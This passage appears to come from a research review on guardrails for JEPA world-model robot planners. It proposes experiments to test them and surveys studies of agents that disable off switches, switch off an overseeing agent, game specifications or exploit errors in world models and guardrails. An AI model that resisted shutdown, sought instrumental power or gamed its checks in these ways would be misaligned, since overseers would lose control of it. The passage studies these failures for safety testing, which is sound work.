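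Their world model follows LeWorldModel but encodes each image as only 5 to 48 numbers. The planner also receives the changes between recent embeddings, which indicate speed. To define the limit, the team rendered safe and unsafe scenes in the simulator, labelled them with a known rule, and trained a classifier on their embeddings. Training therefore still requires physical labels, although the planner doesn't use them.

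For each step $k$ of a plan, SLS² requires

$$g(\hat s_k)+\eta+\tau_k\le 0 .$$

The classifier's score $g$ is negative for a state $\hat s_k$ that looks safe. The margin $\eta$ covers the classifier's errors and comes from conformal calibration on held-out unsafe images. The margin $\tau_k$ covers the world model's errors. SLS² computes it from a calibrated bound on the error of a single prediction, by finding the states the robot could reach if errors within that bound occurred at every step. The correction rule keeps this set from growing too quickly, and a further constraint keeps the whole set close to the embeddings in the calibration data.

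The team compared SLS² with other methods on three simulated tasks, using about 35 start and goal positions for each. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to keep its second joint out of a forbidden range of angles. In Cube, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump without touching it. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within the limit.

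| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Penalty for leaving known safe states | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Learned shield with a learned recovery policy | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Hard constraint without margins for model error | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| The same, restricted to familiar embeddings | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |

SLS² also reached the goal without a violation in 100%, 94% and 89% of runs. Planning took 0.36 seconds per step in the first two tasks and 0.65 seconds in Rope, hardly longer than with the plain constraint.

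The most informative comparison is with the plain constraint, which uses the same world model and classifier but has no margins for the world model's errors. With the plain constraint, the gripper broke the height limit in about three quarters of runs. Restricting the planner to familiar embeddings hardly helped, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' earlier finding that plans with badly wrong predictions often look familiar to the model.

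In Cube and Rope, the learned shield did no better than using no limit. According to Nath and colleagues, the network that predicted whether the arms could still recover failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones in Rope. JEPA-Shield's backup was braking. A shield is therefore only as reliable as its prediction of when the backup still works, which is much easier to make for a car that can stop. Since the team built or adapted the competing methods itself, other researchers might get better results from them.

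The guarantee in *Pixels to Proofs* is weaker than the title suggests. The team set the miss rate for the world model's errors at 10% for Reacher and Cube but 40% for Rope. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix, they came from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the two sets overlap, the measured errors are probably too small. The proof also assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with errors in the recordings, and selection by a planner makes that less plausible. Even with no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%.

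The team also ran its planner on two real KUKA arms holding a rope, with only a colour camera for input. In the two runs it shows, the arms stretched the rope to match a goal image and moved it forwards. These tests used the basic planner without any safety constraint, so they show that planning works on real hardware but don't test the guardrail.

SLS² has the advantage of enforcing a learned limit on a soft object, which no simple formula describes well, but its planner again had a fixed and fairly small search budget. The planner started from the best of 2,560 sampled plans in two tasks and 12,288 in Rope, then improved that plan using the slope of the cost function.

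### A shield without learned parts

Zhong and colleagues, who work at a Chinese robotics company, completely separate ranking plans from rejecting unsafe ones. A JEPA model ranks 16 candidate plans by expected progress and risk. A shield then removes any plan that fails one of eight fixed checks, which cover things such as joint limits, collisions with mapped obstacles and whether the robot could still stop in time. The shield contains no trained network, so errors in the world model cannot make it accept a plan that it would otherwise reject.

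They ran 600 simulated episodes of household-style tasks with each version of the system.

| Version | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot policy alone | 18% | 54% |
| JEPA ranking only | 9% | 59% |
| Shield only | 4% | 55% |
| Shield with random choice among candidates | 7% | 31% |
| Shield and JEPA ranking | 3% | 62% |

The shield accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, and the difference between 4% and 3% could be due to chance. Some collisions still occurred, so fixed rules are not enough either. The checks depend on a map of obstacles and a model of the robot. Zhong and colleagues note that the checks offer no protection from a transparent object that the sensor misses or a person who steps in after the check.

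With the same shield, choosing plans at random led to more than twice as many collisions as using the JEPA ranking. A shield's failure rate therefore depends on the plans it receives. The ranking in this experiment favoured plans with low predicted risk, but a planner that searched hard for fast routes might send the shield more unsafe plans that it wrongly accepts. The study used only 16 candidates per decision, which is too few to test this.

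### The closest existing test

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* comes closest to testing a fixed guardrail under heavier search. A simulated robot had to reach goals without entering hazards. A network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and a plan could reduce this distance, minus a safety margin, by at most 5% per step. Two sampling planners, CEM and MPPI, ranked every plan that followed this rule above every plan that broke it.

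The smaller search scored 3,072 plans per decision and the larger one scored 393,216, 128 times as many. On the easier task, the violation rate rose from 18% to 26% with CEM and from 23% to 24% with MPPI. The rate changed little on the harder task. The study's main comparison uses 120 episodes per task for each planner, and with that many episodes, even the rise from 18% to 26% could be chance.

For every planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the guardrail had already flagged as unsafe. The planner had found no plan that passed and had no backup, so it executed the best plan available. If a quarter of episodes ended in a violation, only about 0.5% to 2% of episodes had a violation that followed a plan the guardrail had passed.

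This supports the defenders' case more than the overall violation rates suggest. The guardrail was rarely wrong about the plans it accepted, but the system lacked a safe way to stop. However, the network used distance sensors instead of camera images, which made its task much easier.

The study also found that a wider margin can increase violations. With a planner that combines sampling and gradient-based optimisation, the violation rate on the harder task was 13% with a 20 cm margin and 43% with a 50 cm margin. The wider margin often left no acceptable plan nearby, so the robot had to execute an unacceptable one.

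### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have held a guardrail fixed on a JEPA planner, raised the search budget in several steps, and counted both true violations and refused safe plans. The study that increased the number of plans 128-fold compared only two budgets and did not count refusals. A small laboratory could run the full experiment in a simple simulator.

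1. **Freeze the guardrail.** The team trains one network to estimate clearance from predicted embeddings and calibrates its margin at the smallest budget. It then uses the same estimates in a penalty, a hard constraint and a shield, so that only the method of enforcement differs.
2. **Raise the budget.** Each decision uses about 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and then a million plans. The team varies samples and iterations separately.
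3. **Execute the chosen plans.** The simulator carries out each plan and records any violation.
4. **Execute a sample of refused plans.** This shows how many of them were safe. The team should draw the sample from the planner's own candidates at each budget. If it used one fixed set of plans, the refusal rate could not change, because the guardrail doesn't change.
5. **Run two controls.** One has no guardrail. The other uses the simulator's exact clearance, which shows how often the tasks allow a safe plan at all.

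The team should report violations after accepted plans separately from violations after flagged ones. A rise in violations after accepted plans would mean that a larger search finds more errors in the guardrail, as the critics predict. A rise after flagged plans would suggest that the backup is missing or unreliable, which the designers could fix without changing the guardrail network. The team should also report how often the agent completes its task and how often the backup is used.

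A further test would measure the conformal guarantee directly by counting, at each budget, how often the real path of the selected plan leaves the calibrated margin. If selection does not weaken the guarantee, the share should stay at or below the promised 5%. If it climbs to 20% or 50%, the guarantee has failed for the selected plans, even if the robot has not hit anything. This test needs far fewer episodes than a comparison of rare violations, and it could be done with JEPA-Shield's existing system.

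The shield should also run once with its verdicts hidden from the planner, so that it checks only the final plan. If accepted plans break the limit more often when the planner can use the verdicts, as it can in JEPA-Shield, and this gap widens as the search budget grows, the search is finding plans that exploit the shield's errors. Hiding the verdicts would probably trigger the backup more often, because the planner would keep proposing plans that the shield rejects.

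The test needs a manageable amount of computing. LeWorldModel scores about 9,000 plans in under a second, so a million would take less than two minutes. Running 300 episodes is usually enough to detect a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 5%. With ten decisions per episode, the largest budget would take about four days on one graphics card for each method of enforcement.

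## Testing for instrumental subgoals in long-horizon planners

Guardrail tests count violations of limits set in advance. LeCun's critics also worry about actions that help an agent but that nobody thought to prohibit. For example, an agent might collect tools, prop a door open or disable its own off switch because this makes its task easier. These are instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help with many goals, even though its cost function doesn't include them.

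A tester can count this behaviour in a simulator by requiring three conditions:

1. The planner secures an object, a position or an option that its cost never mentions.
2. It does so across many different goals.
3. It stops when the tester makes that thing useless.

A robot that moves a cup out of the way to open a drawer may meet the first condition, but that alone is ordinary problem solving. The second condition tests whether the planner also secures the same thing for other tasks, and the third rules out habits and accidents.

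The first condition is hard to check when the goal is given as an image. If the image shows a door propped open, propping it open is part of the task, and if it shows the door unpropped, the cost function penalises propping it. The tester can avoid both problems by scoring only the agent's own position, decoded from the embedding, as Singh did in TwoRoom.

### Why different goals might lead to the same subgoal

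In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, each with a reward, and define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

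$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can obtain when the reward function is $R$, and the average is over many reward functions. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and cannot change its reward there. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

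Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many worlds in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. The proof swaps rewards between matching states, so that each reward function favouring the smaller set of options has a counterpart favouring the larger one. For example, suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and the agent cares only which room it ends up in. If each room is equally likely to be the best, the second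 door is the right choice three times out of four.

The theorem is about optimal agents that know their world exactly. A JEPA planner compares a few thousand plans in an inaccurate model, so it might miss the option-preserving plan or misjudge it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but testers still have to measure whether a particular planner preserves its options.

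Several objections also affect how to design a test. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown is much less than accumulating resources at other agents' expense, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from one to the other. A test should therefore report the two behaviours separately. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent instrumental goal (one that helps with a wide range of final goals), but proves that no such goal can rank every pair of options, so the theory makes no prediction in many situations. Tests are clearest in worlds where the resource adds possibilities without removing any.

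An agent can also achieve its goal better by pursuing it directly than by gaining power first. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses this objection to predictions of power-seeking and replies that the best plan may combine the two. The reward function can also make an agent seek shutdown instead of avoiding it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent that goes straight to shutdown because every other state has a negative reward. Testers therefore need to calculate whether an instrumental act would increase the agent's total reward in each test world.

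### A door that is shut half the time

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 50 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 8 steps and leads through a door that is shut half the time, in which case the attempt fails. The other route takes 12 steps because the agent first wedges the door open. Their expected values are

$$0.5\times 50-8=17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50-12=38 .$$

The cost function has no term for the door or the wedge, but a plan that wedges the door scores 21 better than one that leaves it alone. A guardrail that penalizes touching the door therefore needs a penalty above 21 to prevent the wedging. The table shows which route an accurate planner would choose.

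| Planning horizon | Touching the door is free | Touching it costs 10 | Touching it costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 steps | Finds no route to the goal | Finds no route to the goal | Finds no route to the goal |
| 8 to 11 steps | Direct, worth 17 | Direct, worth 17 | Direct, worth 17 |
| 12 steps or more | Wedges the door, worth 38 | Wedges the door, worth 28 | Direct, worth 17 |

With an 8-step horizon, the planner leaves the door alone with or without a guardrail. Finding no violations at this horizon would therefore not be evidence that the guardrail works.

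The advantage of wedging also depends on the probability $p$ that the door is shut. Wedging gains $50p$ but takes 4 extra steps, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 8%. If the planner wedges the door when $p$ is 50% but not when the tester lowers $p$ to 5%, usefulness explains the wedging much better than habit does.

The example simplifies the off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which tests whether agents resist interruption. A gridworld is a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In the original, a cell on the way to the goal freezes the agent half the time, and a button on a longer path disables the freezing. The direct path takes 8 steps and the path with the button takes 12. The agent loses a point per step, and a frozen agent keeps losing points until step 100. The direct path is therefore worth −29 on average. The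 button path is worth 67 points more, so a 25-point penalty for pressing the button would not make the direct path the better choice.

Planners like V-JEPA 2-AC cannot account for these odds because they predict only one future for each plan. If the model predicts an open door, the direct route scores 42 and the planner never uses the wedge; if it predicts a shut door, the route scores −8 and the planner always uses it. Tests of such planners should therefore use a subgoal whose benefit is certain. For example, fetching a key might take two extra steps but open a gate that saves six. Because the usual JEPA task cost doesn't penalize steps, the tester should add a penalty or set a horizon within which only the route with the key reaches the goal.

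### Matched worlds

The main comparison is between worlds that differ only in whether the resource is useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why this matters. In one gridworld, a language-model agent reliably fetched the key it needed to open a door. In a second, the researchers removed the door, but the now useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. Without the second world, they could have mistaken part of this attraction to keys for instrumental reasoning.

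For a planner with a world model, four versions of each world would cover the main possibilities.

| Version | What the tester changes | What an instrumental planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The door is always shut unless wedged | Use the wedge |
| Helpful | The door is shut half the time, or the wedge saves steps | Use the wedge if the horizon is long enough |
| Useless | The door never shuts | Ignore the wedge |
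| Wrong side | The goal is on the agent's side of the door | Ignore the wedge |

The version of the test in which the planner can only get through by using the wedge is a positive control. If the planner can't use the wedge there, we can't conclude anything from its failure to use it in other versions.

The model needs some visible sign of whether a door can shut, such as the door's colour. The team should train a second model with the colours reversed, to tell whether the planner is responding to the wedge's usefulness or just to the colour red. The team should also record the training data with random or varied movements. If the demonstrators always picked up the wedge, a planner that starts its search from learned proposals could simply copy them.

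The tester should spread the goals over the whole map and run each one at several horizons, such as 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps. In the door example, wedging should first appear as the horizon increases from 8 to 12 steps. The tester should also start some runs four steps along the longer route, so that the remaining 8 steps fit within the 8-step horizon. If the 8-step planner then uses the wedge, only its horizon prevented it from doing so before.

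An agent may bump into a wedge by accident, especially in a narrow corridor, so as a baseline the tester should execute random plans of the same length and count how often the agent secures the wedge. A second baseline keeps the planner and cost function but replaces the predictor with an untrained one. Alrasheed and colleagues used this control in their robot tasks, and the planner with the untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, even with nearby subgoals. Any wedging that still occurs with the untrained predictor does not depend on what the model has learned.

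The tester should run every world with the guardrail off and on, and can also gradually raise the penalty for touching the door. A planner with an accurate model should stop using the wedge when the penalty reaches a value between 20 and 22. If it still uses the wedge at 40, its model may overestimate the wedge's benefit or fail to predict the contact.

A guardrail that names the door makes the test easy for LeCun's side. In a harder version, someone would write the guardrail without seeing the test worlds. Each world should then contain at least two useful resources, because a planner that must leave the wedge alone may take a key instead.

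If the planner secures the resource in 10% of worlds where it is useless and 30% of worlds where it helps, testing about 60 worlds of each version gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four versions at four horizons and two guardrail settings would require 1,920 episodes. At twelve decisions per episode and one second per decision, this would take six to seven hours on one graphics card, though longer horizons would add to the time.

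### Instrumental act, model error or accident

A planner might fetch a wedge because its world model wrongly predicts that the wedge moves the agent closer to its goal. This is called model exploitation, and on video it can look exactly like an instrumental subgoal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a definition that helps to separate the two. An action has instrumental value if it leads to a better expected outcome than an alternative, assuming the agent follows the same rule afterwards in both cases. The comparison includes the downsides of both choices and depends on a model, so an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may be useless in reality.

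For a planner, the tester can measure this value with two searches that use the same budget. One may only use plans that secure the resource $r$, and the other may only use plans that don't. The predicted gain is

$$\hat\Delta_r=\min_{a\,\text{without}\,r}\hat C(a)\;-\;\min_{a\,\text{with}\,r}\hat C(a),$$

where $\hat C$ is the predicted cost. The tester then executes both winning plans in the simulator and computes the true gain from their true costs. In worlds with chance events, this takes many runs of each plan.

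If both gains are positive, securing the resource was instrumental. If only the predicted gain is positive, the planner exploited an error in the model. If the predicted gain is zero or negative and the planner secured the resource anyway, the likely cause is either a poor search or a side effect of pursuing something else. The tester should repeat the searches with different random seeds, because one lucky sample could change the sign of a small gain.

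A planner may also pursue a subgoal because it learned it from demonstrations. *FF-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner in which a network trained on demonstrations of a task proposes several series of intermediate states. CEM plans towards the first state in each series, and the robot executes the plan with the lowest cost. If the demonstrators wedged the door, the network may propose a wedged door even if no search has found it useful. Testing the planner in the version of the world where wedging the door is useless would help to reveal such copying.

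### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have run this comparison on a JEPA planner. The closest results come from other kinds of agent.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the off-switch world for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Neither agent planned with a world model. Both had an incentive to press the button that disables the off switch, but A2C learned to press it and Rainbow ignored it. Earlier theory predicted this difference from the way the two algorithms learn, but Rainbow's result also depended on a small change to how the program recorded interrupted actions. An incentive to disable an off switch is therefore not enough to predict that a trained agent will do it. A planner that searches at the moment of decision may be more predictable, because it chooses to press the button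 whenever its search finds that plan and its model predicts the benefit.

Later work has reused these worlds mostly to study other agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language-model agents in them. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a more complex successor that tests for side effects. The agents they trained performed their tasks well but caused a lot of unintended change. Side effects are a different problem from instrumental subgoals, since an agent can break something without gaining anything.

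*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a calculated threshold like the 21 in the door example. In a small simulated world, a "mother" agent can interrupt a "child" agent's reward, and the child can switch her off. By this calculation, the child does best to switch her off when its reward for care is less than about 0.82 times its own reward. In the simulation, the child often switched the mother off in all five runs of each training condition labelled STOP. With training by correction, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero. According to the paper, the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward to keep the child from switching her off, so a fixed penalty could become too small as the task becomes more valuable.

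Designers can also remove the incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in gridworlds where an agent can press buttons that delay its shutdown. They changed the reward to train agents to choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown and to pursue their goals well in either case. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. A JEPA planner's behaviour isn't trained this way, so its designers would have to build the same indifference into its cost function.

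Dreamer agents are closer to JEPA planners because they learn a world model, though they use it to train a policy instead of searching before each action. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) rewarded a Dreamer agent for empowerment, a measure of how strongly its actions affect what happens next. The agent explored poorly and never got through a bottleneck to the rest of the gridworld, while agents with other rewards got through. This result doesn't support the idea that seeking control leads an agent to expand its reach. However, the experiment doesn't test instrumental subgoals, because it rewarded control directly.

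A suitable Dreamer testbed already exists. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained DreamerV3, with a 17-million-parameter world model, on small gridworld tasks that include fetching a key for a locked door. The agent imagines 15 steps ahead, and episodes last roughly 10 to 80 steps. The study was about forgetting, but a team could add a matched world with an unlocked door with little extra work.

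### How far ahead JEPA planners look

An instrumental subgoal often requires moving away from the goal first. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single-level planner that scores plans by distance to the goal gets stuck in any state from which nothing within its horizon is closer to the goal, even if its model is perfect and its search is exact. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action ahead in its published robot tests, so it could hardly have discovered a detour to fetch a tool.

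Longer plans exist, but planning horizons are usually still short. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a target can be before the model stops ranking an expert's actions above random ones. With five-step plans, the limit was 5 to 10 control steps for the five encoders they tested, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. On recordings from a different real robot, the released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions for a target one step ahead but was close to chance at ten steps.

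The limit increased when the plans became long enough to reach the target. The model then ranked expert actions reliably up to at least 20 steps ahead, and it was still useful at 30 steps in a further test. With replanning, 30-step plans raised success from 30% to 52% using six times as much computation, and to 47% using the same amount. A 12-step test like the door example is therefore possible with current models in simple simulated worlds, if the tester sets a longer horizon than usual.

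Better prediction does not guarantee better long-range planning. Of three versions of LeWorldModel that Singh discusses, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. A tester should therefore choose the model by its success on long, known tasks, such as the necessary version of the door world, rather than by its prediction error.

The number of steps in a plan can also be misleading. *GeoWorld* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) plans three or four steps ahead, but each step is a labelled human action from an instructional video, such as "take out the shell", so four steps may cover several minutes. GeoWorld beat V-JEPA 2 by about 3 percentage points on three-step plans and 2 on four-step plans. The plans are never executed. A plan counts as successful only if it exactly matches the recorded sequence, so the benchmark would mark a useful detour as wrong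 if the person in the video hadn't taken it.

### Hierarchical planners

Several planners published in 2026 look further ahead by planning at two levels. The upper level makes a coarse plan and passes its first predicted state down as a subgoal, and the lower level finds the movements to reach it.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced one such planner, HWM, and tested it on a real Franka robot arm. Given only a photograph of the final result, HWM picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of trials. Single-level V-JEPA 2-AC never succeeded at this task without the intermediate photographs that people had supplied in its original tests. HWM also raised success from 30% to 70% on drawer tasks, some of which required moving down before moving sideways, and from 17% to 61% in Push-T with goals 75 steps away.

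*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives every level its own embedding. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs. In another world, they lost the position of a second object that sometimes jumped to a random place. A door that opens and shuts at random could disappear from the upper levels in the same way, leaving the top planner with no reason to wedge it. The effect was weak in manipulation tasks, where objects and robot move at similar speeds. A tester should still probe every level for the door and the wedge.

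The planner by He and colleagues, RS-JEPA, comes closest to showing instrumental behaviour on a real robot. Its upper levels learn where the level below ends up when it pursues a subgoal, which steers them away from subgoals that the lower level cannot reach. In one task, a cup blocks a drawer that the robot has to open. In another, the robot has to open a drawer before taking out a cube. The table gives successes in 20 trials. Metro-WM, one of the comparison systems, takes its subgoals from images of past experience.

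| Planner | Blocked drawer | Cube in a closed drawer |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 3 | 1 |
| HWM | 4 | 2 |
| H-JEPA | 3 | 4 |
| Metro-WM | 7 | 5 |
| RS-JEPA before practice | 3 | 1 |
| RS-JEPA after practice | 12 | 9 |

On the blocked drawer, the difference between 12 and 3 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 12 and 7 could be. On a set of long household tasks in simulation, RS-JEPA succeeded half the time with goals 179 steps away, compared with 32 steps for V-JEPA 2-AC.

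These results show that a JEPA planner can find a useful intermediate step, but not that the step meets the definition of an instrumental subgoal. The robot received a goal image, which presumably showed the drawer open and the cup out of the way, so the cost function may have depended on the cup's position. The team reports no trials in which the cup stood nearby without blocking the drawer, so we don't know whether the robot would have left it alone. The robot also practised for 360 episodes before the final test. The missing trials would require the same arm, a different position for the cup and a wider range of goals.

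If only the lower level of a hierarchical planner has a guardrail, the upper level can keep proposing subgoals that the lower level is not allowed to pursue, and the robot gets stuck. If only the upper level has one, it may miss a collision on the path between two widely spaced subgoals. The test should therefore run with the guardrail at the lower level only, at the upper level only, and at both.

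### What a null result would mean

Suppose a planner with a five-step horizon never wedges the door in 60 helpful worlds where wedging takes 12 steps. By the rule of three, its true rate of wedging in such worlds is probably below 5%. This result is useful for deploying that planner with that horizon, and it supports limiting the horizon as a safety measure. It is not evidence that the guardrail works or that a longer search within the same five steps is safe. It also provides little evidence about the same model with a hierarchical planner on top.

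The tester can make the result more informative by shrinking the world. If the direct route takes 3 steps and the route with the wedge takes 5, both fit within the horizon, and their expected values are 22 and 45 respectively. A planner that uses the wedge when it is necessary, but not when it is only helpful, would then count against the critics' prediction. The tester would first need to check that the model predicts the benefit, because an inaccurate model could produce the same behavior.

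A null result with long horizons would be stronger evidence, especially if it held for several resources and for a guardrail whose author had not seen the test worlds. It would still apply only to the resources tested. Leike and colleagues make the same point about their gridworlds, which can reveal a safety problem but cannot prove that none exists.

A positive result needs careful interpretation too. As in Russell's coffee example, a planner that wedges the door has only computed the best plan for its objective, and a larger penalty would stop it. The result would count against LeCun's position if the planner kept finding useful resources that the guardrail's author had not thought of, and if each new guardrail only led it to another such resource.

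## Using the record of Dreamer and MuZero agents as evidence

JEPA planners are about two years old, and few experiments have tested them with guardrails. Two older families of agents, Dreamer and MuZero, also choose actions with learned models that predict embeddings, and research on how such agents fail goes back to 2018. Their record is useful evidence about JEPA planners only where the agents are alike in the relevant ways.

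### How Dreamer and MuZero choose actions

Dreamer trains a policy, a network that outputs an action directly, without searching. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model turns observations into embeddings and predicts how they change with each action. It also predicts the reward, the number that the agent tries to maximise. The policy trains on sequences that the world model predicts, usually 15 to 20 steps long, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow. The agent then acts in the real environment, and its experience becomes new training data for the world model.

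MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari video games, searches before each move. Its model learns to predict rewards, promising actions and the value of a state, meaning the total future reward expected from it, but not images. The search runs repeated simulations to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation follows a branch, favouring actions that have a high estimated value, that the policy network rates highly, or that earlier simulations rarely tried. It then adds a new state at the end of the branch and passes that state's value back up the tree. MuZero tends to play the action that the simulations visited most, and its policy network learns to imitate the search.

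The usual JEPA planner has no learned reward, value or policy, since its task objective is to minimize the distance to a goal embedding. A trained guardrail network would add a learned score to the planner.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards

Suppose a guardrail penalises any spilled liquid that the camera can see. A planner might swing a full cup because its model wrongly predicts that nothing will spill, which is model exploitation. Or it might slide a tray over a puddle, correctly predicting that the camera will no longer see the liquid. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the written objective in a way its designer didn't intend. A more accurate model would prevent the first failure but could make the second easier. Only model exploitation makes a plan's predicted penalty differ from the penalty it actually receives.

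*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the difference formally. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi) .$$

Both sides use the same reward function and differ only in the predicted consequences. In reward hacking, the paper's term for a wrong reward, the reward functions differ instead. The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large, continuous range of policies, some such pair of policies almost always exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly. But two nearly equal policies are enough to meet the definition, and the proof doesn't show that a planner would find a harmful pair. The paper therefore also defines a version that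 ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which that version cannot occur.

Specification gaming is common among AI agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, many reported by the researchers involved, and distinguishes agents that game their training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. However, there appears to be no documented case of specification gaming by DreamerV3, its successor Dreamer 4 or MuZero. This is weak evidence that they don't do it, because researchers mostly test these agents in games where the score defines success, so the written goal can seldom differ from the intended one.

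An older Atari experiment is more relevant to guardrails. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites a 2018 study in which agents learned from a frozen reward predictor. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents eventually earned high predicted rewards and low actual scores. The agents played the real games, so errors in a world model could not have caused the gap. LeCun's guardrails are also meant to be immutable, and a frozen guardrail network could have the same weakness.

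### Training inside a dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case of model exploitation. The experiment used a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the agent must dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The world model learned from 10,000 games of random play. It compressed each image into 64 numbers and predicted the next ones, along with whether the agent would die. A small policy with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside the model's simulation of the game, or "dream".

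In early runs, the policy found ways of moving inside the learned model that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks among the possible futures it predicts.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
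|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policies with nearly perfect dream scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the first row, because the policy's own movements made them vanish. In the first row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the policy didn't need to learn to exploit the model.

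This result suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC could have the same problem, since it also predicts a single future for each plan. Adding noise is only a partial remedy, because the best temperature was identified by scores in the real game, and choosing by dream scores alone would have selected the worst one.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) found the same problem in a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. A policy trained in imagined games of 1,400 steps, then played real games against the built-in opponent. Two training runs repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then collapsed to between zero and eight. During one collapse, reward in the imagined games correlated with real wins at only 0.23. Real kills correlated with real wins at 0.84, because the policy was learning to stop fighting.

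The penalty for dying contributed to the collapse. The model overestimated how much experience a hero could gain by playing safely, and this error combined with the penalty to make avoiding fights look profitable. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. A guardrail penalty could similarly combine with a model's error to produce behaviour that neither would cause alone.

Two changes turned the collapse into steady progress. The world model kept training on the policy's newest real games, and a second penalty kept the policy close to the version that had won most often. The final policy won 421 of 600 real games from the side of the map that the supplied opponent also wins from, and none from the other side. With the policy's training method held fixed, retraining the model added 9.2 percentage points. These results support LeCun's case for testing and repair more than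 Agrawal and colleagues' weak results with a similar method do. But Kieto's model received exact game data instead of images and relied on some handwritten rules.

Agents trained on fixed data can still succeed. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it practise in the game. In 1,000 real episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time, a first for an agent trained only on recordings. Training in imagination improved on the policy that only imitated the recordings, and a penalty kept the new policy close to the imitating one. The team also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra successful ones, so that it would not become too optimistic. A JEPA trained only on successful demonstrations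 could become too optimistic.

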